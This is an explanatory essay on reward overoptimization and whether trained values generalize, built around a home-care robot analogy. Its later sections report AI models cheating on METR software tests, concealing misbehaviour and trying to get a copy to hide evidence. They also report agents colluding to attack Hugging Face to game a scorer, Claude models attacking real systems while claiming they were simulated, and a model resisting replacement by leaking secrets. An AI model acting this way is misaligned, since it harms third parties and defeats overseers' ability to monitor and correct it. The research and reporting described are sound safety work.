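Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable choice. A model that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better proxy, so correcting an objective doesn't automatically correct a system that has already learned from the old one.

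In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind updated the reward model and the language model continuously. Their system also estimated its reward model's uncertainty and asked for judgements on the pairs of answers where they would be most informative. With fewer than 20,000 judgements, it matched the usual method with 200,000. The researchers extrapolate that with a million judgements, it would match the usual method with a billion. This projection doesn't conflict with Aouad and colleagues' limit, which applies when developers choose all the comparisons in advance.

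The judgements in this experiment came from a simulated rater, a reward model trained on real human choices. The same rater marked the final answers, so a system that learned to exploit the rater's mistakes would have counted as an improvement.

### Training a newcomer on an old reward

In most of these experiments, researchers train a system with a reward model and then examine the system's behavior. Good behavior doesn't prove that the reward model has learned the right objective, because the model may have learned only enough to correct that particular system.

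In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze learned rewards and used them to train new agents from scratch. They simulated the preferences, so they knew the true reward. In one task, which was to make a simulated two-legged animal run, giving the first agent more training between rounds of feedback made it run better, but the new agents ran worse.

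McKinney and colleagues suspect that the better-trained first agent produced mostly good examples for comparison. The reward model learned to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but its training examples showed little of how an agent gets from bad running to good. Similarly, if nurses had only rated videos of competent robots, their ratings might not teach an untrained robot to stop dropping pans.

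Their other task had two rooms, and the agent had to stay in one of them. The first agents seldom visited the other room, so the data hardly constrained the reward model's predictions there, and it sometimes gave that room high scores by accident. Some new agents sought those scores and earned almost no true reward, while others did better than the agents before them. When the researchers averaged five reward models, the accidental scores got smaller and every new agent did at least as well as its predecessor.

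*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a related failure in a simple grid world. A learned reward closely matched the true one in its training environment but was based on a different rule. In a changed environment, it would have directed an agent to an object that destroyed the agent's goal, and the agent would have earned nothing.

These tasks are small, and a language model has already learned from text what a sensible answer looks like before it is trained on a reward. Wolf and colleagues' results are also more encouraging. Their most reliable method restarted the language model in every round, and the latest reward model trained it successfully. That reward model had learned from the answers of both weak and strong models, the kind of variety that McKinney and colleagues think their rewards lacked.

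### An agent that exploited its own simulation

Systems can exploit a learned world model too. In *World Models*, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to simulate a video game in which the player survives by dodging monsters' fireballs. They then trained an agent entirely inside the simulation. In early trials, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. The trick was useless in the actual game, where it did not affect the monsters.

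Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by using a setting they called temperature to make the simulation more random, which made its mistakes harder for the agent to exploit. The scores are the average number of time steps the agent survived.

| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
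| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moved at random survived 210 steps in the real game, so the agent with the highest simulated score had learned nothing useful. This is much like overoptimization of a reward model. The researchers discovered it by letting the agents play the real game.

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Michael Janner and colleagues (2019) limited how far ahead an agent could predict with its learned world model. The agent started from situations it had encountered and predicted only a few steps from each. Short predictions help because errors accumulate. If each predicted step has a 2 percent chance of going badly wrong, a five-step sequence has a 90 percent chance of avoiding such an error, while a hundred-step sequence has only a 13 percent chance. On one task, making a simulated four-legged robot walk, the method needed 300,000 steps of experience to match what a leading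 method without a world model achieved with 3 million.

Later systems have trained for much longer inside their models. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent named Dreamer 4 on recordings of people playing Minecraft. The agent then practised only in its learned simulation. Obtaining diamonds in the real game can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in 0.7 percent of attempts. Training also penalized the agent for straying too far from how people played in the recordings, much as developers penalize a language model for moving away from its starting point. Exploitation of world models is therefore manageable in some settings, though the low success rate shows that the task was still hard.

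A world model can also learn from its own failed plans. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), Arjun Parthasarathy and colleagues point out that developers train a world model to predict what happens next but then use it to search for actions, and the search can lead to situations where its predictions are poor. One of their remedies is to carry out the planned actions in an accurate simulator and train the world model on what actually happens, which corrects its predictions in the situations the search leads to.

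### Whether new ratings repair rewards in the same way

Wolf and colleagues' method has the same structure. The language model finds answers that the proxy scores too highly, the gold model gives the correct scores, and the next proxy is trained on those scores. In these experiments, new ratings correct a learned reward much as new observations correct a world model, but only partly.

But the gold model makes this comparison too favorable to rewards. It never gets tired or changes its mind, and whatever it prefers counts as correct. With real raters, there are two gaps to close. If V is the true value of an answer, H is the value that people's ratings imply and U is the proxy's score, then

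V − U = (V − H) + (H − U).

New ratings can shrink H − U, the difference between the ratings and the proxy, but not V − H, which includes the systematic errors in people's ratings that MIRI warned about.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their work and mention a case in which a system exploited such an error. In 2017, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. More ratings of footage from the same camera would have rewarded the trick again. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that let the raters judge depth.

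The gold model may also miss some of the proxy's failures. Both are language models that learned from similar text, so they may share mistakes that a person would notice, and the experiment would count those mistakes as good answers. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest that repeated retraining can leave a system and its evaluator with the same blind spots. This is a hypothesis about a general tendency, and Wolf and colleagues' rising scores can't test it because their experiment's design can't reveal the gold model's blind spots.

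World-model experiments also use stand-ins, such as video games, which are much simpler than a kitchen. But when the home-care robot moves from a simulator to a real kitchen, its developers can replace simulated results with measurements, such as how far the robot rolls on a wet floor.

Real people's judgements are closer to what developers want than a gold model's are. When a judgement rests on a factual mistake, a better view of the scene can correct it, as it did with the robotic hand. But if raters accept the same facts and still disagree about the stove, as the daughter and the doctor might, more ratings will only show which opinion is more common.

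## Whether trained values hold in new situations

Suppose the daughter, the doctor and the nurses finally agreed about the stove, and the home-care robot did what they wanted in every case they tried. It would still face new situations. It might learn that the family plans to replace it, or the family might give it a chore that nobody could finish, with a checklist that records only whether the chore is done. The robot's training examples would be compatible with many ways of acting in such cases, some good and some terrible.

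### The same cheeses, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining*, a 2026 Anthropic paper by Li, Wichers and colleagues, describes training two copies of a small language model to express the same preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. These examples would fit someone who cares about affordable food, someone who favors American products, or someone with no deeper reason for the preferences.

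Beforehand, the researchers had trained each copy on documents discussing a different model spec, a description of how a developer wants its model to behave. They wrote one spec that explained the cheese preferences by affordability and another that explained them by a liking for American things. They call this training stage midtraining because it comes after the main text-prediction stage and before fine-tuning, the further training on examples of good answers.

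After identical fine-tuning on cheese, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese examples. Like the ambiguous choices in Ashkinaze and colleagues' benchmark, the cheese examples fitted two explanations equally well, so they couldn't change the odds between them, but the documents had already shifted those odds. What a model reads about values can therefore affect the preferences it later expresses, as well as how well it predicts other people's. This supports the inference from commonsense to values.

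Li and colleagues then tested a case closer to the robot that is about to lose its job. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company secrets. The model had been fine-tuned only on short conversations. Midtraining on a spec about self-preservation, followed by fine-tuning, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Fine-tuning that included written reasoning about the spec, but without midtraining, left the rates at 48 and 14 percent, although with enough examples it matched the midtraining result on the second model.

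The reasons in a spec also mattered. When the documents listed bare rules, the first model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify harm in 20 percent of cases. Adding reasons cut this to 2 percent, while adding more detailed rules cut it only to 12 percent. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that reasons also help with a rule unrelated to values. If a model learns from maths problems to put its final answer in a box, the examples leave open whether it should do the same for other questions. So even examples unrelated to values can leave a model's behavior in new cases undetermined.

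### Whether the lesson lasts

A model may also lose a value during later training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) taught a small model compassion for animals through documents, but the method's advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated fine-tuning.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a model a written set of rules, checked that it had adopted them, and then rewarded it for breaking one. It learned to break the rule about as thoroughly as a model that hadn't been taught the rules, though more slowly. In nearly all of its harmful answers, it first argued that the rule didn't cover the request, while the other model did this in only about a third.

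A model that argues its way around a rule still knows the rule. That knowledge gave the model little protection here, and the problem lay in the training signal, which the researchers had deliberately designed to reward the wrong thing. Explaining the reasons for the rules also made little difference, which limits how far one can generalize from Li and colleagues' result. But some of the lessons survived another round of training, which rewarded cheating on coding tasks. Afterward, on written tasks of a different kind, the models with the earlier lessons cheated about half as often as the one without them. These results come from one fairly small model, and few developers would reward harm so openly. They are more likely to do it by accident, as when a test can be passed by cheating.

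### Bad habits that spread

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training a model to behave badly in one kind of task can make it behave badly in others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

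The researchers also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code to use in a class on computer security. The assistant wrote the same code, but this model didn't become misaligned, so the insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the effect. The first model seems to have learned that it was the kind of assistant that harms people who trust it, and to have behaved that way in other situations.

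Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different models and different kinds of bad training data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, with some questions bringing out much more misalignment than others.

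The experiment on financial advice also tested whether fine-tuning had destroyed the model's representation of honesty. The researchers extracted a pattern of internal activity associated with honest answers from the original model and added it to the misaligned model's activity. The misaligned model's honesty score rose to 79.4 percent, higher than the original's, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to about 24 percent. The pattern should have had little effect if the representation had been destroyed, so it seems more likely that the model still represented honesty but relied on it less.

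Common remedies may only hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that a model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its original bad training. A robot repaired in this way might pass every inspection in the clinic but lie to the daughter only in a kitchen like the one where it learned to hide spills.

These experiments concentrate one kind of bad example in a way that ordinary training doesn't. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cautions that models trained so narrowly may be poor stand-ins for normally trained ones. The experiments show that a narrow lesson can generalize to other situations, but not how often this happens by accident.

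It is also hard to predict how training a model on one value will affect others. In a *May research note* on the structure of values in language models, researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters to respect one restriction at a time, such as telling no white lies, and measured how this changed its respect for eight others. Predictions based on how similarly the model represented each pair of values had a correlation of about 0.32 with the measured changes. When the researchers instead used the changes in a different model trained the same way as the prediction, the correlation was about 0.63. So the changes follow some pattern, but developers can't yet predict much of it without running the training.

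### Good habits that spread

If models apply bad lessons in new situations, they might apply good ones too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), using fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They generated realistic conversations in which these traits were difficult to maintain, and wrote criteria for a good answer to each. The conversations made up 5 percent of one model's reinforcement learning, while a second model had the same amount of training without them.

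The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of safety and helpfulness. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten tests they checked, so the gain came from what they rewarded, not the topics.

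A further experiment found the reverse of emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on good behavior in health conversations only, then tested it on other subjects, and it improved on 17 of 19 tests. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6 to 40 percent, although the health conversations contained nothing about code. That is a large gain, but still a poor score for honesty.

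They also fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, one that had received the beneficial training and one from before any reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell on tests scored from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall without beneficial training | Fall with beneficial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health advice | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
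| Following OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the bad behavior spread much less in the one given the beneficial training. However, the other model had no reinforcement learning, so Jagadeesh and colleagues can't rule out that any long period of reinforcement learning would have had a similar effect.

Part of the general improvement might have come from the beneficially trained model refusing more often. It refused 23.9 percent of requests on the safety tests, compared with 13.2 percent for the other model, and 2.7 percent in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5 percent. But when the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused, the beneficially trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

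A model might also have learned to recognize tests and behave well in them. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real users, and the model did better on 14 of these, by 3.6 points on average. The average gain on the other 37 was therefore about 11.5 points. Real conversations may offer less room for improvement, or some of the larger gain may depend on the tests being artificial. Even so, these results are the strongest evidence here that trained values carry over to new situations, and they suggest that a developer can improve a model's behavior even in situations the developer didn't foresee.

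### Flattery that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI said that ChatGPT also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked useful, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings can favor agreeable answers.

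OpenAI's usual tests hadn't caught the sycophancy, and none of the tests it used to decide on a release were specifically for it. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

GPT-4o's flattery probably did not come from ignorance of values, since the model could presumably have explained what is wrong with flattering someone into a bad decision. The training signal was flawed, even though the ratings may have accurately recorded what users liked when they read an answer. A man told that his plan to quit his job is brilliant may well click the thumbs-up and regret the answer six months later. The ratings captured something like his stated values but missed his reflective ones. Carroll and colleagues had described this danger of training on ratings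 that people give after an answer has influenced them.

The same signal would also distort facts, since people may reward an answer that confirms a false belief.

### A high score on a test of software

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. METR found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task doesn't allow.

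| How METR treats attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts them as failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference depends on how METR applies the rules about acceptable methods.

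The case complicates the idea that machines can safely optimize whatever a program can check. The target was very easy to check, since software either passes its tests or doesn't, but a check on the result may reveal nothing about how the model got it. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed evaluator can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. A checkable target still has an advantage, because METR could state the rules, look for violations and recalculate the result. Nobody could do the same for an old woman's last ten years and work out how they would have gone without the flattery.

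METR didn't investigate what in GPT-5.6 Sol's training led to the cheating. It noted that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so in some attempts the model may have misunderstood which methods were allowed. Misunderstanding can't easily explain why the model also concealed misbehavior, as METR noted, or why it sometimes tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence, as OpenAI reported. A system that hides what it did probably represents it as something people would object to. A flawed training signal may also have contributed, if earlier training rewarded passing results regardless of how the model got them.

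### What the agents were trying to achieve

The next month, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. Nearly all of the agents ran an unreleased research model, and about 5 percent ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

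The agents seem to have wanted a passing score. Many had tasks they couldn't solve in the permitted way and were looking for a general way to get the automated scorer to pass them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others.

The agents realized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. One agent recognized the activity as malicious and decided not to take part, but more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active during the main period quickly joined.

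This is the clearest case here of a system failing to act on what it knew. Yudkowsky and Soares had this kind of failure in mind when they distinguished understanding human values from caring about them. But the agents behaved as if they had some human values. Most people admire making sacrifices to help one's peers, but most also think that helping them can't justify breaking into somebody else's computers. The agents had something like the first value but gave far too little weight to the second.

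The investigation didn't cover training, so it doesn't show how the agents came to behave this way. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they readily accepted requests from one another. The impossible tasks also gave them a strong incentive to cheat. Developers can remove both influences and isolate their tests better, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

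### A convenient mistake about the facts

Anthropic's models also attacked real organizations during security tests, and the company changed its explanation of why. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

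At first this looked like a factual error. A model that sincerely believed it was in a simulation might have had good values, just as someone who crashes a plane in a flight simulator has done nothing wrong. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In September, after studying these incidents and a fourth, it published an assessment that contradicted this explanation. Khursheed and colleagues summarize one finding, that a Claude model had justified continuing to attack real targets by arguing that they were simulated.

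Factual mistakes are harder to distinguish from bad values here than in the wet floor example, where the robot's mistake made it hit the table. A model that wrongly believes a target is simulated can still attack it successfully, so the belief doesn't cause a failure that would correct it. The belief also serves as a justification for continuing, much like the arguments in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, where a model decided that its rule didn't cover the case.

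### Good conduct and what the reports leave out

These failures are a small part of what the systems do. Most people who ask a chatbot for a recipe or help with a letter get something reasonable. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment, even the model without beneficial training scored 94 percent on one set of alignment questions. OpenAI's newer models have scored better on the beneficial traits than its older ones, though they remain relatively weak on openness to correction.

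The incidents can look rare. TechSpot reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found its three original incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. But a run can't reach the internet by accident unless somebody has left a connection open, and the total doesn't show how many runs had one. At OpenAI, the attackers were a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents in the experiment, but more than nine in ten of those active in the group when the attack began. A thousand afternoons of honesty from a robot reveal little about what it would do if lying would save it from replacement.

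Test results have a similar limit. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, its true rate of misconduct in situations of that kind could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, since

(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05,

so a model with that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect record. For a system that handles a million such situations a day, this would mean 300 failures daily. And the calculation doesn't cover situations unlike the tests at all. When a developer decides that a model is safe enough to release, it also has to judge how much harm the failures could do and how well safeguards would contain them. That judgement may be sound, but the company making it also sells the model.

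Outside investigators have some independence but limited access. OpenAI had to approve METR's June report before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the main model involved. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They say they can't rule out deliberate deception in its analysis. But they also report seeing more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' reasoning, which is much better evidence than a company's summary.

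Even complete transcripts might not reveal why the agents behaved as they did, because the reasoning a model writes down may not include everything that influences its choices. According to The Decoder, METR would want a full investigation to find out, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. This could take weeks or months. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the company's own incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period in question.

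GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct partly reassured METR, because the model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR thinks more dangerous tendencies would probably have come to light too. It says it might worry more if a future model showed much less misconduct, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. The daughter would face the same problem after a year without a complaint about the robot, because it might have become more considerate or learned which of its actions she checks.
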